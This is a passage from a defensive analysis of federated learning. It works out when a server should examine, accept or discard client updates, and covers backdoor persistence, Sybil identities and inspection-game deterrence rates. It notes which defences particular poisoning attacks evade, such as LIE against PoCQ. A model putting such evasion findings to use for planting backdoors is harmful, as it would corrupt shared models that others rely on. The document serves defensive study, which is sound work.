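The same applies to an update from a known offender. If 80% of a sender's updates are bad, the chance that an update is bad after it passes the test is still 0.08/(0.08 + 0.19), or about 30%. Accepting is worthwhile only when this chance is below 4.8%, so the manager should discard the update even if it passes.

A failed test may not justify discarding an update. If only 0.2% of a sender's updates are bad, an update that fails still has a 97% chance of being good, and accepting it is slightly better than discarding it. The test can change the decision only when *b*, the share of the sender's updates that are bad, is between about 0.3% and 32%. It is worth its cost only when *b* is between 0.8% and 29%.

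Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' rule fits the upper threshold, where the choice is between examining an update and discarding it, while Gupta and Vaidya's advice to check unreliable workers more often fits the lower threshold, where the choice is between examining and accepting. The probability of examination should therefore be low for senders with the worst reputations, high for those in the middle and low again for those with the best.

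Suppose a sender's reputation *g* equals the share of its updates that are good, so that *b* = 1 − *g*. With the numbers above, the manager should discard updates unseen below a reputation of 0.71, examine them between 0.71 and 0.992, and accept them unseen above that. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues set their threshold *T* at 0.5, so their manager examines every update from a sender with a reputation of 0.5, although half of those updates would be bad under this assumption. With the other numbers unchanged, that is worthwhile only if *H* is below 7.5. A more accurate test would also help justify it, because a lower miss rate raises the upper threshold for *b*.

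### The thresholds for tests that researchers have measured

In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) measured all the quantities needed to estimate μ, φ and *c*. In their system, FedMAST, the server computes 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction and how the change is spread over the layers. The server normally rejects an update if at least two of three anomaly scores exceed their limits. Another score tracks each participant over time and can cause rejection by itself.

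In the FedMAST experiments, 100 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with ten selected in each of 200 rounds. FedMAST accepted none of the bad updates in five of seven attacks and at most 7.7% in the others. In the six main experiments, it rejected 13.5% of the good updates overall, and from 4% to 24% depending on the attack. It lengthened the run by 9.1%, from 98.5 to 107.4 minutes. These results come from a server that started with a record of 50 attack-free rounds, which a new system would not have.

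The table applies the two threshold formulas to FedMAST and to the three systems that Abed and colleagues compared. A good update is valued at the computation that went into it, so *V* is 1 and *c* is the test's running time as a share of training time. *H* is again 20.

| Test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | *c* | Range of *b* in which examining pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMAST, attack with the fewest false alarms | 0% | 4% | 0.09 | 0.7% to 91% |
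| FedMAST, attack with the most false alarms | 8% | 24% | 0.09 | 1.8% to 29% |
| PoCQ | 61% | 1% | 0.035 | 0.6% to 7% |
| VBFL | 71% | 8% | 0.425 | none |
| LBFL | 42% | 77% | 0.07 | none |

The miss rate largely determines when to discard updates unseen. If a test misses nothing, it is worth running even on a sender whose updates are 90% bad, because the occasional good update justifies the examinations. With PoCQ's test, the manager should discard a sender's updates unseen once more than 7% of them are bad. False alarms and the computation needed for testing matter more at the lower threshold, where they are the main reasons to accept an update unseen.

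VBFL's test would be worthwhile only if a good update were worth more than about twice the computation used to produce it. LBFL's test would not be worthwhile under the tested conditions, however much a good update was worth, because it rejected 77% of good updates and only 58% of bad ones.

A single false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between honest senders. In the experiments by Subramanian and colleagues, five participants' data sets produced 6.5% of the honest updates but a third of the false alarms. FedMAST rejected 69% of these participants' good updates and about 10% of everyone else's. If the test misses nothing, the lower threshold is 3.8% for the five and 0.9% for the others. A manager that believes 1% of each sender's updates are bad should then accept the five participants' updates without examining them, but examine updates from the others.

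In practice the manager may do the reverse, because repeated false alarms give these participants a bad reputation. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the test for each participant, which would address the cause.

### Four rules applied to the same updates

To compare complete rules, suppose that 1,000 updates arrive from three groups of senders:

- Established senders submit 900 updates, of which 1% are bad (9 bad and 891 good).
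- Known offenders submit 60, of which 80% are bad (48 bad and 12 good).
- Newcomers submit 40, of which 10% are bad (4 bad and 36 good).

The manager can apply one of four rules to updates from established senders, newcomers and offenders. The first is to examine every update. Under the discard rule, the manager examines all the established senders' updates and half of the others, and discards the rest unseen. Under the audit rule, it examines a tenth of the established senders' updates and accepts the rest of theirs unseen, but examines everything from newcomers and offenders. The three-way rule is the same as the audit rule, except that the manager examines only a tenth of the offenders' updates and discards the rest of theirs unseen.

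In the last row of the table, the manager makes the best choice for each group according to the thresholds. It examines updates from established senders and newcomers, and discards everything from offenders. Net value is the number of good updates accepted, minus 20 for each bad update accepted and 0.1 for each examination.

| Rule | Examinations | Bad updates accepted | Good updates lost | Net value |
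|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine everything | 1,000 | 6.1 | 47 | 670 |
| Discard rule | 950 | 3.5 | 70 | 704 |
| Audit rule | 190 | 13.4 | 6.9 | 645 |
| Three-way rule | 136 | 9.1 | 17 | 727 |
| Best choice for each group | 940 | 1.3 | 58 | 761 |

Examining every update lets in more bad ones than the discard rule does, because the test passes about five of the offenders' 48 bad updates. Under the audit rule, most of the bad updates that get in come from established senders. They send nine, and about eight get in because the manager examines so few of their updates.

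The three-way rule does better than the other three rules and needs the fewest examinations. Making the best choice for each group adds another 34 to the net value but requires about seven times as many examinations. Of established senders' updates, 1% are bad, which is just above the lower threshold of 0.8%, so each extra examination gains only 0.03. If only 0.5% were bad, examining them all would lose value.

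The ranking depends heavily on *H*. The next table gives the net value of each rule as *H* changes and everything else stays the same.

| *H* | Range in which examining pays | Examine everything | Discard rule | Audit rule | Three-way rule | Best choice for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3% to 59% | 762 | 757 | 846 | 863 | 874 |
| 10 | 1.7% to 44% | 731 | 739 | 779 | 818 | 827 |
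| 20 | 0.8% to 29% | 670 | 704 | 645 | 727 | 761 |
| 50 | 0.3% to 14% | 487 | 599 | 244 | 455 | 722 |
| 100 | 0.2% to 8% | 182 | 424 | −426 | 1 | 666 |

The audit rule does better than the discard rule when *H* is below 14. The three-way rule does better than both until *H* reaches 24, and above that the discard rule does better. When bad updates are very harmful, accepting any update without examining it is a mistake, even from a sender with a 99% record. At *H* = 100, the manager should not even examine newcomers' updates, because the few bad ones that pass the test would do more harm than the good ones are worth.

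The two approaches may therefore differ partly because of different views of how much harm a bad update does. Gupta and Vaidya expect later training to repair it, which implies a low *H*. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues never let an unexamined update into the model, which makes sense if *H* is high.

### Why examine at random

If the manager knows *b* and it does not change, choosing at random has no advantage over always choosing the better option. The expected value of examining with probability *e* is *e* times the value of examining plus (1 − *e*) times the value of the alternative. This is a straight line in *e*, so it is highest at 0 or 1 unless the two values are equal.

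Gupta and Vaidya's adaptive rule gives checking probabilities between 0 and 1 because it squares both the loss of efficiency and the chance of a faulty update before adding them. Without the squares, the rule would switch abruptly between checking every round and checking none. For example, with three cheats that each tamper with probability 0.2, the manager would check every round while the model's loss was above about 1.01, and no rounds below that.

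A limited budget is one reason to examine updates at random. Suppose the manager can examine only 136 updates. Leaving aside the cost *c*, examining a newcomer's update gains 0.66 compared with discarding it unseen, while examining an established sender's update gains 0.13 compared with accepting it unseen. The manager should therefore examine all 40 updates from newcomers and 96 from established senders. The established senders' 900 updates look equally risky in advance, so the manager can pick the 96 at random.

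This allocation has a net value of 736, nine more than the three-way rule with the same number of examinations. The three-way rule does worse because it uses six examinations on offenders, whose updates are not worth accepting even when they pass.

Those six examinations are still useful because the manager learns about senders only by examining their updates. If it never examined updates from offenders or established senders, it would not detect that an offender had reformed or that an established sender had turned bad.

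Estimates near the lower threshold also need a lot of evidence. Even if the test never erred, a sender whose updates were bad 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of passing 100 examinations in a row. The problem is greatest for newcomers, who have no record.

If the manager always accepts updates from senders above a certain reputation, a sender who reaches that level can submit bad updates without risk. Examining updates at random keeps senders from knowing which ones are safe to tamper with.

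### When harm does not add up

The calculation assumes that ten bad updates do ten times as much harm as one. This is doubtful for backdoors, which are planted errors that appear only on inputs with a feature the attacker has chosen, because a single update can sometimes plant one.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes experiments in which the server selected one attacker for one round. The attacker wanted an image classifier to label cars with certain features as birds, or a text model to complete a sentence with a chosen word. The backdoor worked almost every time right after the attack and then gradually weakened. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. Even a fairly poor backdoor in the text model kept working for more than 20 rounds.

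If one bad update is enough to do the harm, all four rules offer little protection. In the example of 1,000 updates, the chance of accepting at least one bad update is 97% under the discard rule and above 99% under the other three. Even the best choice for each group leaves a chance of about 75%, and the next 1,000 updates carry the same risk. The manager would do better to limit how much any single update can change the model.

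Such a limit should work against the attack in these experiments, because the attacker had to enlarge its update greatly to outweigh the others. When it sent an update of ordinary size trained on mislabelled data, a single round had no effect. Researchers disagree about how realistic the enlarged version is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls replacing the whole model in this way less realistic, and adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as training continues. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) treats one enlarged update per attacker as the more practical case, since attackers cannot count on the server selecting them repeatedly.

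Attackers may need only a few updates, even if one is not enough. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a single attacker that the server would select about five times in 50 rounds. They tested 12 defences and report that the backdoor worked 70% to 100% of the time in most settings.

The results from Subramanian and colleagues suggest how harm grows with the number of bad updates accepted. They compared FedMAST with FLAME, which groups similar updates, limits their length and adds noise, and with AlignIns, which examines the direction of updates. The table shows three of their attacks, with three or four attackers among the ten participants selected per round. The success rate is the share of test inputs with the attacker's chosen feature that the model misclassified as the attacker intended.

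| Attack | Defence | Bad updates accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGA, which imitates the direction of honest updates | FedMAST | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| | FLAME | 50.3% | 94.7% |
| | AlignIns | 53.8% | 100% |
| DBA, which splits the backdoor among attackers | FedMAST | 0% | 0.9% |
| | FLAME | 15.8% | 89.5% |
| | AlignIns | 18.9% | 90.2% |
| 3DFed, in which attackers take different roles | FedMAST | 0% | 1.2% |
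| | FLAME | 20.3% | 85.3% |
| | AlignIns | 28.1% | 99.0% |

FedMAST accepted 7.7% of the bad updates in the LGA attack, but the attack's success rate was barely higher than in attacks where it accepted none. FLAME stopped five out of six bad updates in the DBA attack, accepting only about 0.6 per round from four attackers, yet the backdoor still worked about 90% of the time. Harm seems to stay low for the first few bad updates, rise steeply and then level off. However, FedMAST also takes the median of the updates in suspicious rounds, which probably reduced the effect of the bad updates it accepted, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how many were accepted.

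If harm follows this pattern, *H* depends on how many bad updates are already getting in. One more matters little when very few are getting in or when so many are that the backdoor already works, and it matters most between those extremes. A manager that has cut acceptance from 50% to 16% may have gained almost nothing, but a further cut to a few per cent could defeat the attack.

### How long the harm lasts

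*H* also depends on how long a backdoor survives. *Chameleon* (2023) measures a backdoor's lifespan from the round in which poisoning ends, using a minimum success rate. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of minimum greatly affects the measured lifespan. They tested a model that detects crimes and accidents in surveillance video, which one of four participants taught to overlook such events in poor light. The table gives the average number of rounds, out of roughly 900 after an intermittent attack ended, in which the backdoor reached each success rate.

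| Success rate | Rounds at or above it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 40% | 15 |
| 30% | 137 |
| 25% | 336 |

The lower figures may overstate the backdoor's lifespan, because a detector will miss some events in poor light even without an attack. The attacker also had an unusually large influence, with 38% of the training videos. By another measure, the backdoor lasted an average of 120 rounds before its success rate fell below 25% and stayed there. The two measures are hard to reconcile unless the second smooths out short-term fluctuations.

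Kaur and colleagues also tested an attacker that poisoned its updates continuously. The backdoor's peak success rate was 77% instead of 57%, but the rate stayed at or above 25% for 301 rounds, slightly fewer than after the intermittent attack. Bad updates that arrive later, while a backdoor is fading, may do more to prolong it. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) reports that backdoors survive better when an attacker keeps poisoning the data for later updates. *Neurotoxin* (2022) measures how long backdoors last while only honest participants continue the training, after attacks that range from a single round to continuous poisoning.

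If people use the model only after training ends, a backdoor that has faded by then does no harm. The manager should therefore use a higher *H* for updates that arrive shortly before release. Raising *H* from 20 to 100 moves the range in which examining is worthwhile from 0.8%–29% to 0.2%–8%. In the last rounds, the manager would therefore examine all updates from established senders and discard newcomers' updates without examining them. If people use the model during training, as with text prediction on phones, the manager also has to count the harm a backdoor does before it fades.

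## How newcomers get examined

A participant's reputation changes only when the manager examines one of its updates. If the manager discards unexamined updates and never examines anyone at reputation 0, a newcomer who starts at 0 stays there however good its data are. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues therefore have the manager examine updates from participants at reputation 0 with a positive probability, 1 − *p*₀, because the manager needs the community to survive. This probability determines how long an honest newcomer waits to be examined and how much an attacker can gain by creating new identities.

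### Learning only from examined updates

A bank that lends only to people who have already repaid a loan has the same problem. It never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, so it cannot correct its opinion of them.

Examining an update can therefore be worthwhile even when the update itself is not. As before, a good update is worth 1, a bad one does 20 in harm, each examination subtracts 0.1, and the test passes 10% of bad updates and rejects 5% of good ones. Suppose 40% of newcomers send only bad updates and the rest send only good ones. Examining a newcomer's update and accepting it if it passes has an expected value of −0.33, so a manager that considers one update at a time would discard every newcomer's updates forever.

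The manager could instead test two updates from each newcomer without using either, and would lose at most 0.2 per newcomer by doing so. About 55% of newcomers pass both tests, and more than 99% of those are honest. Each later update from a newcomer who passed is worth about 0.85, even if the manager accepts it without testing. That averages 0.46 per round over all newcomers, so the manager recovers the loss if newcomers stay for one more round.

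The calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent. But an honest participant with unusual data may fail every time, and a bad update that resembles honest ones may pass every time, so in practice the manager would learn less from two tests.

### How long an honest newcomer waits

Under the 2021 rule, a newcomer that always sends good updates earns δ/2 for each one the manager examines. It therefore needs 2*T*/δ examined updates to reach the threshold *T*, above which the manager examines everything. With *T* = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, that is 100 updates.

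The newcomer has to send more than 100, because the manager discards some of them unseen. At reputation *g*, the manager examines an update with probability 1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀*g*/*T*, so the newcomer sends one divided by this probability for each examination. Adding up these numbers from reputation 0 to *T* gives the total wait in epochs, if the newcomer sends one update per epoch:

(2*T*/(δ*p*₀)) · ln(1/(1 − *p*₀))

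The table shows the result for *T* = 0.5 and δ = 0.01.

| *p*₀ | Chance that the first update is examined | Epochs to reach *T* | Good updates lost on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 139 | 39 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 185 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 256 | 156 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 465 | 365 |
| 1 | 0 | never | all |

The wait grows slowly at first and then without limit as *p*₀ approaches 1. It also grows with batch size, because δ is 1/*b*. With batches of 1,000 updates instead of 100, a newcomer at *p*₀ = 0.5 would wait about 1,390 epochs, which may be longer than the training run.

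The formula leaves out three features of the protocol, including the reward for forwarding other participants' good updates. If a newcomer earned as much from forwarding as from its own updates, the wait at *p*₀ = 0.5 would halve to about 70 epochs, which matches the earlier estimate for participants who all start together. A newcomer gets less forwarding work than they do, because established participants choose forwarders whose reputation is at least *T*. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues describe the participants above *T* as a community whose members raise each other's reputations.

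Normalisation also puts late arrivals at a disadvantage. If the best participant gains 0.01 per epoch, everyone's reputation shrinks by about 1% per epoch. A newcomer at *p*₀ = 0.5 who gained reputation only from its own updates would then be halfway to *T* after 139 epochs, and would approach *T* without reaching it. However, the simulated participant that reformed at epoch 100 reached the honest participants' level by about epoch 360. It must have gained some reputation from forwarding, or normalisation must have slowed it less than this estimate assumes.

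The tolerance α, which lets a participant submit through someone slightly more reputable, shortens the wait a little. At the simulated value of 0.03, the manager would examine all of a newcomer's updates after about 127 epochs. The tolerance could also help newcomers when *p*₀ is 1. A participant at reputation 0.03 could submit a newcomer's update, and the manager would examine it with probability 6%. This works only if someone has a reputation above 0 but no higher than 0.03, and nobody does when everyone starts at 0.

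False alarms matter more than any of these. Each one lowers the newcomer's reputation by δ, twice as much as a good verdict raises it, so a false-alarm rate of φ multiplies the average gain per examination by 1 − 3φ. A rate of 5% lengthens the wait from 139 to 163 epochs. The wait is 233 epochs at 13.5%, the overall rate that Subramanian and colleagues measured for FedMAST, and 495 at the 24% they found under one attack. If the test rejects a third or more of a newcomer's good updates, the newcomer's reputation does not rise on average. FedMAST rejected 69% of good updates from five participants with unusual data. If they had joined under the 2021 rule, their reputations would have remained near 0.

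### Why newcomers start level with offenders

Participants can abandon a bad record if they can easily create new identities. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues make this pointless by starting newcomers at 0, the lowest possible reputation, so an offender who returns under a new name is treated exactly as before.

This protection puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage because it treats them like offenders. In the earlier example of 1,000 updates, where 10% of newcomers' updates and 80% of known offenders' were bad, the manager did best by examining every update from newcomers and none from offenders. If both groups have the same reputation, the manager has to examine their updates with the same probability.

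If the manager favoured newcomers, offenders would have a reason to return under new identities. In the example, newcomers sent 40 updates and offenders sent 60. If offenders sent just 15 of their 60 under new identities, the share of bad updates among newcomers would rise from 10% to 29%. That is the upper threshold, beyond which a newcomer's update is no longer worth examining for its own sake, so honest newcomers could lose the manager's favour too.

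Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this dilemma in online communities where people can easily change their names. They modeled it as a game in which many players repeatedly meet at random. Players have finite lives, can change identity, and occasionally make mistakes. Friedman and Resnick found that substantial cooperation is still possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established reputations. They also proved that no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation.

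The proof suggests that newcomers are treated poorly because anyone can freely create new identities, and that a better reputation formula will not change this. However, the players in the proof deal directly with each other and want to do well in the game. Here, a manager can examine what newcomers send, and an attacker may not care how it is treated as long as some of its poisoned updates get in.

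### Starting reputations compared

Designers have chosen starting values anywhere from 0 to 1. The table shows what an offender could gain from a new identity under each of five systems. Only some were designed with this problem in mind.

| System | Newcomers start at | What an offender gains from a new identity |
|---|---|---|
| Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues | 0 | Nothing if its reputation is already 0 |
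| BOINC | A count of 0 | Nothing, because a failed check also ends its run of validated jobs |
| Christoforou and colleagues, Exponential type | 0.5 | A chance to return to 1, which its old record rules out |
| OpenCLAW-Nexus | 0.5, with high uncertainty | A return to 0.5, but no part in some decisions for 100 cycles |
| *Fast, Private, and Protected* | 1 | A full pardon |

The starting value of 0.5 matters little in the simulations by Christoforou and colleagues, because the group of workers is fixed and everyone starts together. All workers have equal weight in the first vote, whatever the starting value is, and the first audit then replaces that value.

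The value would matter if workers could join later. An Exponential reputation never recovers from a detected lie, so a worker caught once, even an honest one whose computer made a single mistake, would do better to leave and rejoin under a new identity. Such harsh, permanent punishment works only where participants cannot do this.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* trusts every participant fully at the start, which it calls an optimistic view. After each round, the server multiplies the reputation of everyone who took part by 0.85 if the round damaged the model, or by 1.2 if it succeeded, up to a maximum of 1. The server is more likely to choose participants with higher reputations. After ten bad rounds, an attacker's reputation is about 0.2, so returning under a new identity would make it roughly five times as likely to be chosen. The experiments did not test this because they used the same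 12 participants throughout.

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for decentralised federated learning that is meant to distinguish newcomers from participants with mixed records. The system keeps two running totals for each participant, one of good verdicts and one of bad. Both start at 1, as though the newcomer had already received one verdict of each kind. After each round, the system multiplies both totals by 0.95 and adds 1 to the one that matches the new verdict. Reputation is the good total divided by the sum of the two.

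A newcomer's reputation starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.67 after one good verdict and 0.87 after five. This is much faster than under the 2021 rule, which requires 100 good verdicts. The system computes uncertainty as 1 divided by the sum of the totals. A newcomer has an uncertainty of 0.5, while a participant with a long record has about 0.05, even if half its verdicts were bad and its reputation is also 0.5. Participants with an uncertainty above 0.1 cannot take part in sensitive operations. With these settings, a newcomer needs 12 verdicts to get below that limit.

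New identities also have to wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate the combining of updates or take part in votes that require a large majority, but they can train and send updates during this time. These restrictions protect the system's decisions better than they protect the model from poisoned updates. An offender with 20 bad verdicts in a row has a reputation of about 0.03, and the system weights its updates accordingly. If it rejoins under a new identity, its weight returns to 0.5, compared with roughly 0.85 for a proven honest participant.

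BOINC, the system that Anderson describes, doesn't trust newcomers at first, so it checks their results by duplicating the computation. Correct results count immediately. Under the discard rule, by contrast, good updates from newcomers go unused. A manager in federated learning could copy BOINC by examining every newcomer's update and using those that pass, provided it has enough computing power when many newcomers arrive at once.

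### An attacker with many identities

Creating many identities at once is called a Sybil attack. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that starting newcomers at reputation 0 also discourages this, because each identity takes a long time to earn a good reputation. But the attacker may not need a good reputation, since with *k* identities at reputation 0 it still gets *k*(1 − *p*₀) examinations per round, and some of its updates may pass.

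If the manager examines every sender's updates with the same probability *q* and accepts the rest, and the test never errs, each identity gets an average of (1 − *q*)/*q* bad updates accepted before the manager catches it. For *k* identities, the total is *k*(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 900 bad updates for 100 identities and *q* = 0.1. The next table compares the rules for 100 identities that always send bad updates, using a test that misses 10% of bad updates. Under the last two rules, the manager excludes an identity after one failed examination.

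| Treatment of new identities | Examinations in the first round | Bad updates accepted in the first round | Bad updates accepted in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard half unseen, examine the rest | 50 | 5 | 5 per round without end |
| Accept by default, examine a tenth | 10 | 91 | about 1,010 |
| Examine every update | 100 | 10 | about 11 |

The discard rule accepts far fewer bad updates at first, but it never excludes anyone, so after about 200 rounds it has accepted as many as random checking. Examining every update from newcomers and excluding any who fail is much safer, but with a false-alarm rate of 5%, only 60% of honest newcomers would get through ten examinations without being excluded.

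These figures also assume that the test is equally accurate however many bad updates arrive. The distance test's accuracy depends on that number, because the test sets its limit at 1.5 times the third quartile of the distances in the batch. If more than a quarter of the updates in the batch are bad and equally far from the centre, the third quartile equals their distance, so they all pass.

With 100 honest participants above *T*, an attacker would need 34 identities to reach this point if the manager discarded nothing, 67 if *p*₀ = 0.5, and 334 if *p*₀ = 0.9. The discard rule thus multiplies the number of identities needed by 1/(1 − *p*₀), which is little protection if identities are free. A higher *p*₀ would also make honest newcomers wait longer.

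The manager could instead set aside a fixed number of examinations for participants without a reputation. Peer-to-peer file-sharing networks have a similar problem, because newcomers never get to supply a file if everyone downloads from the most trusted peers. These networks can send a fixed share of requests to peers that have not yet earned trust. An attacker can then compete for that share but cannot enlarge it.

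Suppose the manager sets aside ten examinations per round for newcomers, and there are ten honest newcomers. It examines each of them every round, so they reach 100 examined updates after 100 rounds. If an attacker adds 90 identities, they take nine of the ten examinations on average, and the honest newcomers need about 1,000 rounds. Under the 2021 rule with *p*₀ = 0.5, the manager would examine 45 of the attacker's updates per round, but the honest newcomers' wait would stay at 139 epochs. A fixed allowance protects the model and the manager's computing budget, but it lets an attacker with many false identities delay honest newcomers.

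Jia and colleagues tested how well reputation protects votes on whether to accept a new version of the model from a Sybil attack. They added 300 false identities to a network of 1,000 honest nodes and measured how often the vote agreed with a check on public validation data. Votes weighted by reputation agreed with the check in 84.2% of cases, compared with 62.8% when each new identity had to solve a computing puzzle and 47.6% when votes were weighted by a fixed initial stake.

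Many of the wrong decisions must have had some cause besides the size of the false identities' vote, such as disagreement among honest nodes. The 300 false identities had 23% of the votes if all votes counted equally, or about 15% if honest nodes had a reputation of 0.85 and false ones 0.5. A routine decision needed 67%, so the attacker could neither force nor block one if all the honest nodes agreed. The results also come from single runs, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, so they are weak evidence for how much reputation helps.

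### Making new identities expensive

If identities cost something to create, the manager can treat newcomers better without encouraging offenders to return under new identities. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on Friedman and Resnick's paper, calls distrust of newcomers inefficient and lists payments for identifiers and commitments to an identifier among the alternatives. A fee also keeps out honest people who cannot or will not pay it, which is a problem for a project that wants data from as many participants as possible.

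A computing puzzle makes each new identity use a little processor time. The one that Jia and colleagues tested took five seconds, so an attacker could easily create 300 identities with only 25 minutes of computation. A puzzle hard enough to deter the attacker would also burden participants with slow devices, and solving it would give the manager no evidence of whether a participant can be trusted.

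Gorbunov and colleagues, whose participants train on public data and recompute one another's gradients at random, instead require newcomers to do the same work as everyone else. A newcomer joins as follows:

1. It computes gradients for the training examples assigned to it and publishes a signed fingerprint of each one. The others leave its gradients out of the model.
2. Each gradient that a randomly chosen participant recomputes and finds correct counts as an approval.
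3. After *s* approvals, the newcomer becomes trusted. Its gradients now count, and it can check other participants.
4. One missing or false fingerprint leads to a ban, both before and after it becomes trusted.

The newcomer therefore cannot affect the model while being examined, as in the scheme where the manager tests a newcomer's first two updates without using them. But recomputation gives no false alarms, so Gorbunov and colleagues can ban participants after a single failure.

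An attacker gains nothing by dividing its computing power among several identities. Suppose it has one machine and two identities, and computes honestly for each half the time. If a newcomer must pass ten checks (*s* = 10), each identity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all. The attacker can expect about 0.002 trusted identities, compared with one if it uses the whole machine for a single identity. The number of identities an attacker can get trusted is therefore roughly proportional to its computing power.

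A banned attacker can come back by going through the entry period again. Let *c* be the chance that an honest participant checks the attacker in a given step. The attacker must compute about *s*/*c* honest gradients to become trusted, and can then send about (1 − *c*)/*c* bad ones before it is caught. When *c* is small, bad gradients make up about 1/(*s* + 1) of all the gradients it computes, or 9% when *s* is 10. More frequent checks reduce the number of bad gradients per identity but hardly change this share, because they also shorten the entry period. To make attackers do more honest work for each bad gradient, the participants have to raise *s*.

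Gorbunov and colleagues recommend an entry period long enough for the model to recover from an attack before the attackers can return. In their experiments with almost half the participants attacking, 10% of the total training time was more than three times the longest recovery. With about a fifth attacking, 1% was enough. An honest volunteer could accept this wait in a long training run, but someone who wants to contribute for a few hours might never become trusted.

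Gorbunov and colleagues also allow at most half as many untrusted participants as trusted ones, so that an attacker can't overwhelm the checkers with false identities. With 16 trusted participants, eight newcomers can be on trial at once, and other newcomers wait in a queue. A false identity that does no work loses its place the first time an honest participant checks it, but the attacker can keep adding new ones to the queue. Gorbunov and colleagues describe the entry procedure as a heuristic. Their convergence proofs apply only to a fixed list of participants, and they did not test the procedure with participants joining during training.

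This entry requirement depends on conditions that federated learning lacks. Gorbunov and colleagues assume that each gradient is unique and that nobody can reuse another participant's work. This holds when a public seed assigns the training examples and anyone can repeat the computation. If the data are private, an attacker can train once, make small changes to the result and submit it under 100 identities. All 100 would probably pass a distance test or a loss measurement, and the attacker would need little more computation than one honest participant. The manager could reject updates that are too similar, as some systems do, but might then reject honest participants with similar data.

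A manager in federated learning may therefore need another way to limit how many identities each participant can have. If the participants are hospitals or companies, the manager can verify who they are before they join, which largely solves the problem. Verification is harder with phones, because one person can own or simulate many of them. It also conflicts with the anonymity that Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues want to preserve, unless a separate party checks identities and issues each participant a single pseudonym that the manager cannot trace.

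## Senders who adapt to the rule

Every rule based on reputation relies on a sender's past updates to predict its next one. This is reasonable for faulty hardware, or for attackers who poison a fixed share of their updates. But a sender that knows the rule can behave well when that benefits it and poison its updates otherwise, so its record may be of little use in predicting what it will do next.

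### The inspection game

The inspection game models this as a contest between two players. The sender chooses a good or a poisoned update, the manager chooses whether to examine it or accept it unseen, and neither knows the other's choice. Suppose the test never errs. Let *G* be the sender's gain from a poisoned update that the manager accepts (*G* no longer stands for the number of good updates), and *L* the sender's loss from one that the manager catches. As before, a good update is worth *V*, a bad one does harm *H*, and an examination costs *c*.

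| | Manager examines | Manager accepts unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Good update | Sender 0, manager *V* − *c* | Sender 0, manager *V* |
| Poisoned update | Sender −*L*, manager −*c* | Sender *G*, manager −*H* |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the manager always examines, the sender behaves, and the manager would do better to stop examining. Once it stops, the sender starts to poison. In equilibrium both sides therefore choose at random. If the manager examines with probability *q*, a poisoned update earns the sender (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* on average, which is zero when

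*q* = *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the sender poisons with probability *b*, an examination prevents expected harm of *bH*, so the manager is indifferent when *b* = *c*/*H*.

With *G* = 1, *L* = 9, *c* = 0.1 and *H* = 20, the manager examines 10% of updates and the sender poisons 0.5%. Out of 1,000 updates, on average five are poisoned and 4.5 of those get in. Each player's probability depends on the other's payoffs, so doubling *L* nearly halves the number of examinations but leaves the poisoning rate at 0.5%. Halving the cost of the test halves the poisoning rate.

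In this equilibrium, the manager loses 0.1 per update through examinations and accepted bad updates, as much as if it examined everything. It does better by announcing an examination rate slightly above 10% and keeping to it. At 11%, a sender who poisons loses 0.1 on average, so a rational sender stops, and the manager's loss falls to 0.011 per update. The manager may be tempted to stop examining once nobody poisons, so it helps to build the rate into the protocol.

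Real tests require higher rates, because they miss some bad updates and punish some honest senders. With miss rate μ and false-alarm rate φ, the rate that deters poisoning is

*q* = *G* / ((1 − μ)(*G* + *L*) − φ*L*)

At the average error rates that Abed and colleagues measured, this examination rate is 26% for PoCQ and 46% for VBFL. No examination rate works for LBFL because it rejected good updates more often than bad ones. Adaptive senders would also choose an attack that the test misses, such as LIE against PoCQ, and no examination rate would deter them.

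### Reputation as the penalty

A manager usually cannot fine senders, but it can take away a sender's good reputation. *L* is then the value of what that reputation would have brought the sender in later rounds, such as payment or influence on the model. The table shows how the examination rate needed to deter poisoning depends on *L* when *G* = 1 and the test is perfect.

| Value of the sender's reputation, *L* | Examination rate needed |
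|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

The manager must therefore examine nearly every update from newcomers, who have little to lose, but needs to examine few from established senders, who have more to lose. Under the audit rule, the manager also examines established senders less often, but because their updates are more likely to be good.

Environmental regulation offers some support. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, studied enforcement of the US Clean Water Act and found that an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators. This was mainly because regulators seldom had to carry out the threat against infrequent violators, so maintaining it took few resources. Those violators were not much more responsive to penalties than frequent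 ones.

If the manager discards unexamined updates by default, a sender gains nothing from a poisoned update that goes unexamined. If the manager examines an update with probability *e*, the sender's average gain from a poisoned one is *e* · (μ*G* − (1 − μ)*L*). Ignoring false alarms, whether poisoning benefits the sender therefore depends on the miss rate μ, not on *e*. With *G* = 1 and *L* = 9, the sender benefits only if the test misses more than 90% of bad updates. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues accordingly claim that sending good updates is rational "provided that the model manager can detect bad updates".

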